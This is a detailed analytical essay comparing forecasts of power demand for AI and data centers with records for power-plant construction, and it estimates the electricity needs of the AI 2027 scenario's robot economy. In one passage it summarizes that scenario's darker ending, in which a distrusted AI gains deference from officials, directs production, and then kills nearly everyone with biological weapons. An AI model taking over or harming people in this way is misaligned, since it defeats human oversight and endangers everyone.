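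The 7.4 GW figure is probably too low. It implies 274 watts per H100e, half the 550 watts Dean assumed for the new chips of 2027. At Dean's figure, the project would need about 15 GW. Berg and Ho assumed a utilization of 40 percent, which is roughly the share of a chip's theoretical computing speed that a training run achieves. AI servers use a larger share of their rated power, around 70 percent on average, according to an estimate cited by EPRI. If Berg and Ho applied the 40 percent to power as well, that would be enough to explain the gap.

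Private companies have already passed the project's budget. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 GW of power in 2027, though it would not use all of that for one training run.

### RAND and CSIS: forecasts from chips and money

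RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (February 2025) forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. It also forecast that they would need an additional 10 GW in 2025. The 2027 estimate is slightly higher than the 62 GW in the AI 2027 scenario, and RAND reached it without assuming AGI.

RAND based its forecast on AI chip supply growing by 70 percent a year. The published numbers fit if the yearly addition grows at that rate, starting from the 10.7 GW that RAND estimated for the beginning of 2025:

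- Additions of 10, 17 and 29 GW from 2025 to 2027 bring the total to about 67 GW.
- Additions of 49, 84 and 142 GW from 2028 to 2030 bring it to about 342 GW.

These totals are close to RAND's 68 and 327 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI used the same 70 percent, but applied it to the total instead of the yearly addition, and got 140 GW. (Timing explains some of the difference, since their figure seems to be for the beginning of 2030. By the sums above, RAND's total at that point would be about 200 GW.)

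RAND forecasts an increase of about 135 GW in 2030, or three quarters of the combined average power of the plants the world built in its record year. If between half and three quarters of that increase were in the United States, the country would need to add three to four and a half times the combined average power of the plants it built in its own record year. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) lists permits, grid connections and a shortage of transmission lines among the obstacles.

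The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, started from investment. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, published shortly after OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, extends recent trends in spending, works out how many chips the money could buy, and then estimates their power. It has three scenarios, which differ in how long the investment boom that followed ChatGPT lasts:

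- Two years, like the dot-com boom.
- Five years, like the spread of personal computers.
- Eight years or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution of 1870 to 1914.

In the scenario with the longest boom, generative AI adds 83.7 GW to American power demand by 2030, about as much as the peak demand of Texas. The CSIS researchers thought American capital markets could provide the $2.35 trillion of investment this scenario needs, and they considered electricity the most serious obstacle.

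In their model, companies retire chips over five years, which frees some power for new ones. In 2030, companies install 39 GW of new chips, but total demand probably grows by about 33 GW. That growth is 1.5 times the combined average output of the plants the United States built in 2002.

The forecast depends on chips becoming much more efficient. CSIS expected new chips to need 249 watts per H100e in 2030, down from 1,400 in 2024. If they needed 350 watts, the same number of chips would require 40 percent more electricity.

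### Goldman Sachs and the IEA: forecasts for data centers of all kinds

The remaining forecasts cover all data center use, including websites, company software and streaming services, so they start higher than those for AI alone. Most of the projected growth comes from AI.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts demand from American data centers at 31 GW in 2025, 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The bank used a database of individual projects that includes permits, company announcements and satellite images. The bank expected about 95 GW of capacity at the end of 2027 and assumed that data centers use 70 percent of it.

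Developers added 6.4 GW of capacity in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, and Goldman Sachs projects a large acceleration, to 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. The projections seem to include a discount for delays, although the article describes them as scheduled. The 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter of 2026 and the 11.5 GW the analysts expected for the rest of the year add up to 13.7 GW, almost exactly the 2026 figure.

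Historically, 72 percent of the data centers due to open within a year have opened on time. The analysts assumed about 60 percent for the coming year and 50 percent over two years. They wrote that some regions might have to turn data centers away.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that data center demand will grow by 25 GW in 2027. The EIA expects average electricity use by all American customers to grow by only 15 GW that year. Timing explains part of the difference, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile.

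The International Energy Agency (IEA) is much more cautious. In its 2026 update, it expects the world's data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. This would raise their average power use from 55 to 108 GW. The IEA cites shortages throughout the supply chain, including a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Dean's forecast for 2027 also depends on that memory.

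The IEA forecasts that AI-focused data centers will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate of 50 percent. The agency had estimated that AI accounted for 15 percent of data center electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. Growth of 50 percent in 2025 and a tripling by 2030 would bring that to 280 TWh, an average of 32 GW worldwide. Goldman Sachs expects American data centers alone to add more than 32 GW between 2025 and 2027.

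The IEA counts electricity used, while many of the forecasts above count what the hardware could draw. This difference can explain part of the gap, but not most of it. The IEA's forecast can be right only if AI's growth slows soon, but the agency's own satellite tracking shows that the capacity of large AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months.

### BloombergNEF and the limits of the grid

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of American data center capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The firm tracks announced projects and uses past completion rates to estimate how many will open. Its forecast for 2035 rose by a factor of 2.5 in 15 months, from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in the 2026 outlook. The latest increase was mainly due to developers announcing another 101 GW of projects.

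Many of those projects may never open. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that using past completion rates could be "too generous." When a utility in Ohio required financial commitments from large customers, the total power requested by projects in its queue fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

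However, BloombergNEF has underestimated capacity before. The country had over 47 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, 16 percent more than the firm had forecast, according to Utility Dive. Other forecasts for 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, and S&P Global's is above 180 GW.

Some of that disagreement is about the present. BloombergNEF counts about 16 GW in the 13-state PJM grid at the end of 2025, while the 451 Research forecasts in S&P Global (2026) imply about 13 GW for Virginia, which is only one of those states.

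Growing from 47 to 194 GW means adding 147 GW in ten years. Utilities have to connect most of it to the grid, and the most data center capacity they have ever connected in a year is 7.1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). Ten years at that pace would connect 71 GW and leave 76 GW without a grid connection. Gas plants built at the data centers would cover some of this, but BloombergNEF still found a shortfall of 19 GW, so it must have counted on about 57 GW of on-site power.

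BloombergNEF's own article gives a different record, 10 GW in one year. At that pace, utilities would connect 100 GW in ten years and leave 47 GW unconnected, which roughly matches the article's figure of 48 GW of on-site gas that developers would need by 2035. If developers built 57 GW of on-site gas, there would be no shortfall. The higher record fits better with Goldman Sachs's count of 8.5 GW of new data centers in 2025, nearly all of them on the grid, though the two firms may count differently.

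Either way, the forecast requires data centers to get power at 1.5 to 2.1 times the record pace of grid connections. The 58 GW that developers built in 2002 is a record for power plants, not grid connections. A region with enough power plants can still be unable to connect a data center because it lacks transformers or transmission lines. The wait for large transformers can be up to five years.

Building power plants on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the IEA found that it takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand, since the site can't rely on the grid when a generator fails. Meeting 48 GW of demand this way would take 62 to 82 GW of generators. Developers have announced 124 GW, but only a small share is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

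BloombergNEF also made a forecast from expected sales of AI chips, a method closer to Dean's. If nothing else limited construction, those chips would require 207 GW in the United States by 2033, 63 GW more than the main forecast for that year. The firm attributes the gap to energy constraints. Companies could close it by buying fewer chips, replacing old ones sooner or putting more of them abroad.

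The fuel supply for the main forecast looks more manageable. *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US* (Kaufman, Wade et al., 2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects data centers to use an average of about 120 GW in 2035, or 62 percent of their capacity. At that rate, the 71 GW of data centers due to open by 2030 would use about 44 GW on average. BloombergNEF also expects up to 67.8 GW of new gas plants by 2030 and 14.3 GW of closures. If the full net gain of 53.5 GW is available 92 percent of the time, it could supply an average of 49 GW, slightly more than the new data centers would need.

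BloombergNEF expects data centers worldwide to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about four times as much as now. Their average power use would grow by roughly 20 GW a year, or a ninth of the average output of the power plants the world built in its record year.

### The forecasts compared with the building records

The table shows how much power would be added in one year under each forecast. Where a forecast gives only starting and ending totals, the figure is for the final year, assuming a constant percentage growth rate. The national project's 7.4 GW is spread evenly over two and a half years. The American records are 58 GW of nameplate capacity and 22 GW of average power, and the world records are 808 GW and 180 GW.

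| Forecast | Scope | Year | GW added | Ratio to nameplate record | Ratio to average power of record plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Compared with US records** | | | | | |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Largest training run | 2029 | 2–11 | 0.04–0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Epoch AI's supercomputer trend | One supercomputer | Year to June 2030 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Berg and Ho | One national project | Average to 2027 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
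| EPRI and Epoch AI | US AI | 2029 | 18 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dean (AI 2027) | US AI | 2027 | 26 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| CSIS, longest boom | US AI | 2030 | 33 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, capacity | All US data centers | 2027 | 36 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Goldman Sachs, demand | All US data centers | 2027 | 25 | – | 1.1 |
| BloombergNEF | All US data centers | 2030 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| BloombergNEF | All US data centers | 2035 | 18 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
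| **Compared with world records** | | | | | |
| Dean (AI 2027) | World AI | 2027 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| RAND | World AI | 2027 | 29 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| RAND | World AI | 2030 | about 135 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| IEA, average use | All the world's data centers | 2030 | 14 | – | 0.1 |

In AI 2027, a scenario that ends in superintelligence, AI adds 26 GW of capacity in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to add 36 GW that year. Its figure includes data centers for other purposes, but if AI accounts for more than about 72 percent of the new capacity, the bank's forecast has AI adding more than the scenario does. The longest boom in the model from CSIS, a think tank, also requires faster building than AI 2027, though three years later.

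BloombergNEF has the largest total of the American forecasts, but it spreads the growth over ten years. Its yearly additions are smaller than those in AI 2027 and stay just below the average power of the 2002 plants. The forecasts that exceed the American record project fast exponential growth or, in Goldman Sachs's case, a sudden jump in construction.

Most of these ratios hold only if data centers always draw their maximum power. If they draw 70 percent of it, as Goldman Sachs assumes, Dean's American ratio falls from 1.2 to about 0.8 and the CSIS ratio from 1.5 to about 1.05. If the United States hosts at least half of the world's AI, RAND's forecast for 2030 would still require it to add at least twice the average power of its record plants.

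The American record for nameplate capacity added in a year could also be broken soon. Catherine Chang, an analyst at S&P Global, expects developers to add more than 400 GW through 2030. Over five years, that averages more than 80 GW a year, well above the record of 58 GW set in 2002. However, much of the new capacity would be solar panels and batteries. Chang expects about 80 GW of gas plants, or 16 GW a year, compared with the 57 GW of gas plants that developers added in 2002.

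## Power for an economy of robots that doubles every year

In the robot economy of *AI 2027*, robots build the power plants, whereas people build them in the forecasts covered so far. The forecast gives no figure for this economy's electricity use, but the growth rate and an assumed starting size are enough to derive one.

### What happens after 2027

In the darker of the AI Futures Project's two endings for the scenario, the company OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that its own safety team distrusts. By mid-2028 that system's successor, Agent-5, is far more intelligent than any human, and officials almost always accept its advice. The United States and China each fear the other's new weapons, so both set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of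 the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories.

In the scenario, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If the zones were self-sufficient, they would double in about a year, but they grow faster because they can buy what they need from the ordinary economy. In late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robots have filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months they cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

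According to the paper, the robot economy would need its own energy supply once it was as large as the human economy, and its factories would have made huge quantities of solar panels by then. A footnote mentions fusion as another possible source.

In another footnote, the AI Futures Project wrote that growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32 (10^1.5), from an economy that doubles every 20 years. The doubling time therefore falls to 20 / 32 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, which means the economy triples every year.

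### From a doubling time to gigawatts

Suppose an economy uses an average power of E, doubles every T years and always needs the same energy per unit of output. In the first year, it has to add:

E × (2^(1/T) − 1)

With a doubling time of one year, the first year's addition equals E. With a doubling time of 7.6 months, it is twice E, and with 20 years, it is 3.5 percent of E. Each later year's addition is 2^(1/T) times the one before, where T is the doubling time in years.

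The world generates nearly 32,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 3,600 GW. If the robot economy starts with 1 percent of that, it uses 36 GW, a little over half of what Dean expected the world's AI chips to need at the end of 2027. This table shows how much power it would then have to add each year, in GW:

| Year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 7.6 months |
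| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 36 | 72 |
| 2 | 21 | 72 | 215 |
| 3 | 30 | 144 | 640 |
| 4 | 42 | 288 | 1,900 |

The power plants built worldwide in 2025, the record year, should supply an average of 180 GW. If 2029 is the first full year of growth, an economy that doubles every year first needs more new power than that in year 4 (2032), with a record ratio of 1.6. At the scenario's faster pace, this happens in year 2 (2030), with a ratio of 1.2. For an economy that doubles every two years, it happens in year 9 (2037).

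For the first few years, then, even this kind of growth is within precedent, because the robot economy starts small. It begins at 1 percent of today's world economy and reaches the same size after 6.6 doublings, or in a little over four years at the scenario's pace. At that point, doubling all the world's electricity in one year would mean adding 3,600 GW, which is 20 times what the record plants supply and more than 22 times the record rise in generation. Tripling it would take 40 times the record plants.

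The 36 GW is only an illustration, but we can check it roughly using the number of robots. Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimated in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on growth after AGI, that a working robot needs about 1 kilowatt. By his estimates of computing needs, the AI that controls it would need roughly another 0.4 kilowatts if the robot works around the clock. A million robots a month, or 12 million a year, would therefore add about 17 GW a year. That is less than a tenth of the world record, so powering the robots is a fairly small problem. Most of the electricity would go to smelting metal and making everything else the robots build with.

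The scenario's picture of 2030 seems to require faster growth than the rate in its footnote. If the robot economy already used as much electricity as the whole world in mid-2028, which is surely too generous, and doubled every 7.6 months, it would use about 19,000 GW by early 2030. Good solar panels in a sunny place average about 40 watts per square meter, so they would cover around 470,000 square kilometers, or 0.13 percent of the ocean. For panels to fill large parts of the ocean by then, the economy would have to double every few weeks. Perhaps the passage refers mostly to factories and ships, or wasn't intended as an estimate.

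### If each unit of output needs more or less energy

The formula assumes that energy use grows exactly as fast as output. The next table drops that assumption and gives the year in which the robot economy's addition first exceeds the 180 GW record:

| Energy needed | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 7.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | Year 9 | Year 4 | Year 2 |
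| Ten times as much | Year 2 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Twice as much | Year 7 | Year 3 | Year 2 |
| A tenth as much | Year 15 | Year 7 | Year 4 |
| 20 percent less per unit of output every year | Year 31 | Year 6 | Year 3 |
| 40 percent less per unit of output every year | Never | Year 19 | Year 5 |

Efficiency has to keep improving to make a large difference, because a one-time improvement only causes a short delay. If robots needed only a tenth of the energy from the beginning, an economy that doubles every year would exceed the record three years later.

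AI chips do improve that quickly, by about 40 percent a year in computation per watt, but heavy industry doesn't. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum of energy per ton, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and that ratio has hardly changed in decades. If they cut their energy use per ton by 20 percent a year, they would reach the minimum in about three years.

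The robot economy may also need more electricity per unit of output than today's economy, because it would make a lot of metal and machinery and provide few services. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Today's factories also burn a lot of fuel directly, and an economy that ran on solar panels would have to do that work with electricity.

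### Forethought's industrial explosion

The AI Futures Project wrote that it basically agreed with a few pages on this subject by Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "industrial explosion" for what happens when robots can do the physical work of making more robots.

The robot economy grows gradually at first. AI speeds up research, including research on robots, but people still have to build the early machines while AI designs them and manages the work. As robots take over the manual work, the supply of workers stops limiting production, and growth accelerates. More factories also mean more chips and power plants, so AI can grow faster. Forethought expected output to double every few years or even months, based on how quickly people make factories and robots today. It considered it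 possible for output to double in days or weeks at the peak, because some organisms reproduce that fast, but was unsure how fast the peak would be.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a later essay on the same idea, estimates that the growth rate will likely double by the time the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the economy in the worked example starts doubling every six months instead of every year after year 3, it has to add 864 GW in year 4 instead of 288 GW. The record ratio is then 4.8 instead of 1.6.

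Forethought mostly discusses how much energy is available. Humanity's energy production equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Forethought calculated that the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. The 2 percent figure apparently includes all the energy in the sunlight, but solar panels capture only part of it. Total world energy use is about 18,000 GW. Panels producing 40 watts per square meter would have to cover about an eighth of the ocean to supply 100 times that. The area would be smaller if electric machines used less energy than the fuel-burning machines they replaced to do the same work.

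Estimates of the upper limit on energy supply also differ. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could provide around 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today. Binder calculated that covering all land with efficient panels would yield 6 million GW, or about 330 times current energy use. Fusion could in principle supply more power than sunlight, but according to Forethought, fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

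Even the lower ceiling leaves room for the world's energy use to double eight times, so whether the first few doublings can take only a year each depends mostly on how fast people can build power plants.

### How fast energy can grow with existing methods

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives dates for this. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, and data on the equipment each industry owns, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce itself. The calculation assumes that robots and AI replace all human workers and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. It includes no new technology apart from the automation.

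The result depends heavily on where the energy comes from. These doubling times, converted from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, are for factories that run around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance:

| Energy source | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Fossil fuels, as today | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the equipment | 14 months |
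| Nuclear power, at projected 2030 costs | 17 months |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 18 months |

The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but he estimated that building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. The AI in the scenario might accept that damage, since its robots already multiply too fast to avoid pollution.

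These rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. Today's economy would first have to shift toward it, and in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy grows the slowest of the industries that matter for that shift. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is such a small part of today's economy. Energy production is already a large industry, and expanding it takes a lot of equipment. In Binder's model, energy production can't double in the first two years after full automation, even if people consume no more than they do now and all remaining output goes into growth. With realistic construction times, it doubles in about four years and again about two years later.

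Binder modeled the United States, but if the whole world followed the same path, it would add 3,600 GW in the first four years, an average of 900 GW a year, and 7,200 GW in the next two, an average of 3,600 GW a year. Those yearly additions are 5 and 20 times what the plants built in the record year supply.

This pace is much slower than AI 2027's. If robots could do all physical work from the beginning of 2028, the world's electricity supply would double around the beginning of 2032, two years after the scenario's robots run out of room. The two accounts differ partly because the scenario's factories use designs that are generations ahead of ours, while Binder held technology fixed and thought the true rate would probably be higher.

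He also estimated how much faster growth could be without new inventions. Factories without people need no offices, and machines can be cheaper if they don't have to last for decades. When robot labor is cheap, some older methods that used more workers and less equipment, including some from 1947, become attractive again. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would bring the doubling time to four to eight months, a range that includes AI 2027's 7.6 months.

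However, the range does not include a switch to solar power. In the fourth part, an economy that has made some of these changes doubles in about 7 months with today's energy sources and about 17 months with today's solar panels. So Binder's work supports the scenario's growth rate for an economy that burns fossil fuels, but the scenario depicts one that covers the land with solar panels.

### Energy payback

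Solar power slows growth because solar panels take a lot of energy to make. A panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that the essay overlooked payback time and so underestimated how long a solar-powered factory would take to double.

If a solar panel takes P years to generate the energy used to make it, and the economy uses all its electricity to make more panels, its power supply can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1/P. The supply therefore takes at least 0.69 × P years to double (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If P is one year, the minimum doubling time is 8.3 months. This is less than a year because new panels immediately start generating energy to make more, so growth compounds.

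An economy that uses only a fraction of its electricity to make panels grows at that fraction of the maximum rate. Turning this around gives the share of electricity that a certain growth rate requires:

| Panels | Payback time | Shortest possible doubling time | Share of electricity needed to double every year | Share needed to double every 7.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rooftop panels in India (2021) | 0.44 years | 3.7 months | 30% | 48% |
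| Typical panels today | about 1 year | 8.3 months | 69% | 110% |
| Rooftop panels in Canada (2021) | 1.42 years | 12 months | 98% | 156% |
| Solar farms in an all-electric economy (Binder) | 1.6 years | 13 months | 109% | 172% |

The typical figure comes from the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) by Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. It puts the energy payback at about a year, depending on location, and the life of a panel at about 20 years. The two rooftop figures are from an older edition, as reported in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). Both are for the same Chinese-made panel, so they differ mainly because of sunshine. Payback has become shorter partly because manufacturers now use about 2 grams of silicon per watt, down from 16 grams in 2004, according to an earlier edition of the *Photovoltaics Report*.

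With typical panels, the scenario's robots couldn't double their power supply every 7.6 months, because making the new panels would take more than all the electricity they have. In a country as sunny as India they could, and about half of their electricity would be left for other uses.

The usual payback times are also too short for an economy that runs only on solar panels. pv Europe's *Fraunhofer ISE PV Report* explains that the method converts a panel's electricity into primary energy, the larger amount of fuel energy the grid would have needed to generate it. That makes sense while solar power replaces fuel, but an all-solar economy has no fuel to save and can use only the electricity itself. This is probably one reason Binder's figure for an all-electric economy is as high as 1.6 years. His figure also includes the energy that other industries use for the panel makers.

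### Why a short payback doesn't guarantee fast growth

Within about a year, solar panels already generate as much energy as it took to make them. If all their output went into making more panels, solar generation could double in 8.3 months. But it rose by 30 percent worldwide in 2025, and at that rate it takes more than two and a half years to double. Energy supply does not limit this growth. The panels added that year should produce 76 GW on average, so making them took the equivalent of about 2 percent of the world's electricity. Manufacturers could have obtained more energy if customers had wanted more panels and grids had been able to connect them.

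Robots might remove some of those obstacles, but others are physical. The energy payback time leaves out the energy needed to build the panel factory and the smelters and mines that supply it. This hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where a factory makes panels for decades, but it matters more in one that doubles every few months, because most factories are new and have made few panels.

Other industries would also limit growth. When Binder assumed that energy was free, the fastest doubling time in his model only fell from about 7 months to 5.5 months, because the economy still had to make enough steel and machine tools. A reader of the series thought advanced computer chips could be a tighter limit than any of these. Binder was skeptical, since chips make up a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail.

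Construction time matters more as growth gets faster, since the materials in a half-built power plant produce nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Binder gives a formula for a simple economy with one industry. If it would grow at rate a with no delay, and each investment takes L years to become useful, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

AI 2027's doubling time of 7.6 months corresponds to a = 1.1 per year. A plant that takes two years to build has an average delay, L, of about one year, because its builders use some of the materials near the end. With L = 1, the formula gives g = 0.6, and the doubling time rises from 7.6 months to 14. Robots would have to build much faster than people do now to keep up the scenario's pace.

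The energy payback time itself could be much shorter. Binder, with help from Anthropic's Claude, designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to make. The panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well even when it is only half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. The whole system needs to last only one year, because most panels in a fast-growing economy are new.

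This system, including a 1,000-kilometer power line, would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. Counting the energy for the factories and the delays in building them, it could double in 16 days at the fastest. Doubling every 7.6 months would then use only about 3 percent of its electricity.

Nobody has built such a system. Panels with two perovskite layers have worked in laboratories but are not yet used on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours. At about 100,000 GW, nearly 30 times the world's present electricity generation, the panels would also use up the known reserves of iodine and cesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need cesium. Still, energy payback would rule out AI 2027's growth rate only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of more than 10. The constraint applies to the panels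 of 2026, and a superintelligence might escape it by designing better ones.

### Wartime factories, car plants and algae

The AI Futures Project supported its growth rate with three comparisons, none of them directly about electricity.

The first is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, factories switch to making robots about five times faster than that, because a million superintelligences manage the process. This is a good argument for a quick start, because a car factory already has a grid connection and can make robots with the electricity it used to make cars. The first 36 GW in the worked example could come entirely from converted factories. But converting a factory doesn't add to the electricity supply unless the factory starts making solar panels or turbines.

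Binder tested a more general version of the idea by allowing existing buildings and machines in his model to be taken apart and reused wherever they would help most. Even when an unrealistically large part of their value could be recovered, energy production doubled only a few months sooner. Most of the buildings and machines were already being used to make things people needed, and much of the rest was housing, which is of little use for building factories. A wartime government could free more equipment by forcing people to consume less. But postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars made almost no difference, because these goods are less than 2 percent of consumption.

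For the second comparison, the AI Futures Project estimated how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons, though it probably weighs less. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

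The comparison with a car factory shows that one factory can process a lot of material quickly, but it leaves out the steel mills, mines and power plants that the factory depends on, which also have to double. For a power plant, the closest equivalent to producing its own weight is generating the energy used to build it, and that takes longer. In Binder's all-electric economy, the machine tool industry could produce enough to replace its own equipment in about a month. For solar power, this takes 1.6 years, far longer than for any other industry he listed. The comparison therefore describes the part of the economy that can already grow fastest.

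The third comparison is with living things, since plants and insects can double in weeks and bacteria in hours. The AI Futures Project imagined an economy like a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the ocean in two months. Insects and most bacteria live on energy that other organisms have collected, so their doubling times show only how fast something can assemble itself when it has plenty of food.

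Algae are more relevant, because they collect their own energy from sunlight. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours, so it is clearly possible for a solar collector to capture as much energy as it took to build within hours. But Binder pointed out that algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, and a factory needs both. He thought that even advanced nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and move it across a country. If tiny machines could do all their work where they collected the sunlight, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

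## What it shows when a forecast exceeds the record

Several of these forecasts need electricity faster than the United States, or even the world, has ever added it. To conclude that such a forecast is wrong, one has to accept four premises:

1. The record is close to the most that anyone could build in a year.
2. That limit will still hold in the years the forecast covers.
3. The country that needs the power can at best match the record.
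4. The forecast's claims about AI depend on having that much power on that date.

If all four are true, the forecast can't come true on time. How plausible they are depends mostly on the kind of power plant and on how many years builders have.

### Records and the demand behind them

Companies build power plants when they expect to sell the electricity, so the record can be low because demand was weak. American electricity use grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2020, according to the EIA figures in Star-Telegram's *Is energy the real AI bottleneck?* If builders had tried to add more and failed, electricity would have become scarce and expensive. But the average American price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, as Ostrovsky points out.

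Weak demand explains why the United States built so little after its gas boom, but not the record itself. Turbine makers expanded their factories enormously in the early 2000s because electricity demand seemed about to explode, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* counts over 220 GW of new capacity from 2001 to 2005, or more than 44 GW a year. So the 58 GW added in 2002 is what the industry managed when it was trying to build quickly. The boom ended because demand collapsed, so we don't know how much more the industry could have built in a year.

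China is a better test because its electricity use has kept growing quickly. It connected 429 GW in 2024, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal, and 543 GW in 2025. If the 2024 record had been near the limit, builders could not have beaten it by 27 percent. The drop to about 400 GW expected for 2026 follows a change in how China pays for solar power, so it probably reflects demand too. Panel factories are not the limit. Patel and Dean put Chinese production at 1,000 GW of panels a year, which is probably capacity rather than output, since the whole world installed only 500 to 600 GW in 2025.

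But these records are mostly solar. The records for plants that can run day and night have stood much longer, since 2002 for gas and the mid-1980s for nuclear. Weak demand is also part of the reason here, but gas turbine makers now have more than three years of orders waiting. The record is therefore a poor guide to how many solar panels people could install, but a much better guide to how many gas plants they can build in the next few years.

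American electricity demand is no longer weak. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. The 2025 forecast requires 33 GW more each year at the busiest hours. At those hours, PJM, the largest American grid, counts on 78 percent of nameplate capacity from gas plants, 34 percent from onshore wind and 13 percent from solar, according to CSIS. At these ratings, the gas, wind and solar plants the United States added in 2025 provide only about 10 GW at peak, plus whatever the 15 GW of new batteries can contribute. The next few years will show how fast American builders can add power when demand is strong.

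### Solar forecasts that were too low

Energy forecasters have often assumed that construction would stay near its current level, and for solar power they have repeatedly been wrong. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, on the site of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes Auke Hoekstra's graph of the International Energy Agency's projections. Each year, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay flat. Carbon Brief found a similar pattern in the agency's five-year forecasts for all renewables, which showed growth falling in the first year and then holding steady, although actual growth had increased every year for a decade.

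*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace's journalism site Unearthed, compared the IEA's forecasts for 2015 with what happened that year. Commercial forecasters did better, but PV Tech reported that their forecasts were also too low. The table also includes the forecast for 2025 by China's solar trade association.

| Forecast | New solar it projected | Later figure |
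| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA outlooks of 2002 to 2010, for 2015 | 1–5 GW | 50 GW installed |
| Wood Mackenzie in 2019, for each year through 2024 | at most 120–125 GW | about 135 GW installed in 2020 |
| BloombergNEF in 2019, for 2021 | 124–157 GW | BloombergNEF's own forecast rose to 160–209 GW |
| Chinese solar association in February 2025, for China in 2025 | 215–255 GW | 315 GW installed |

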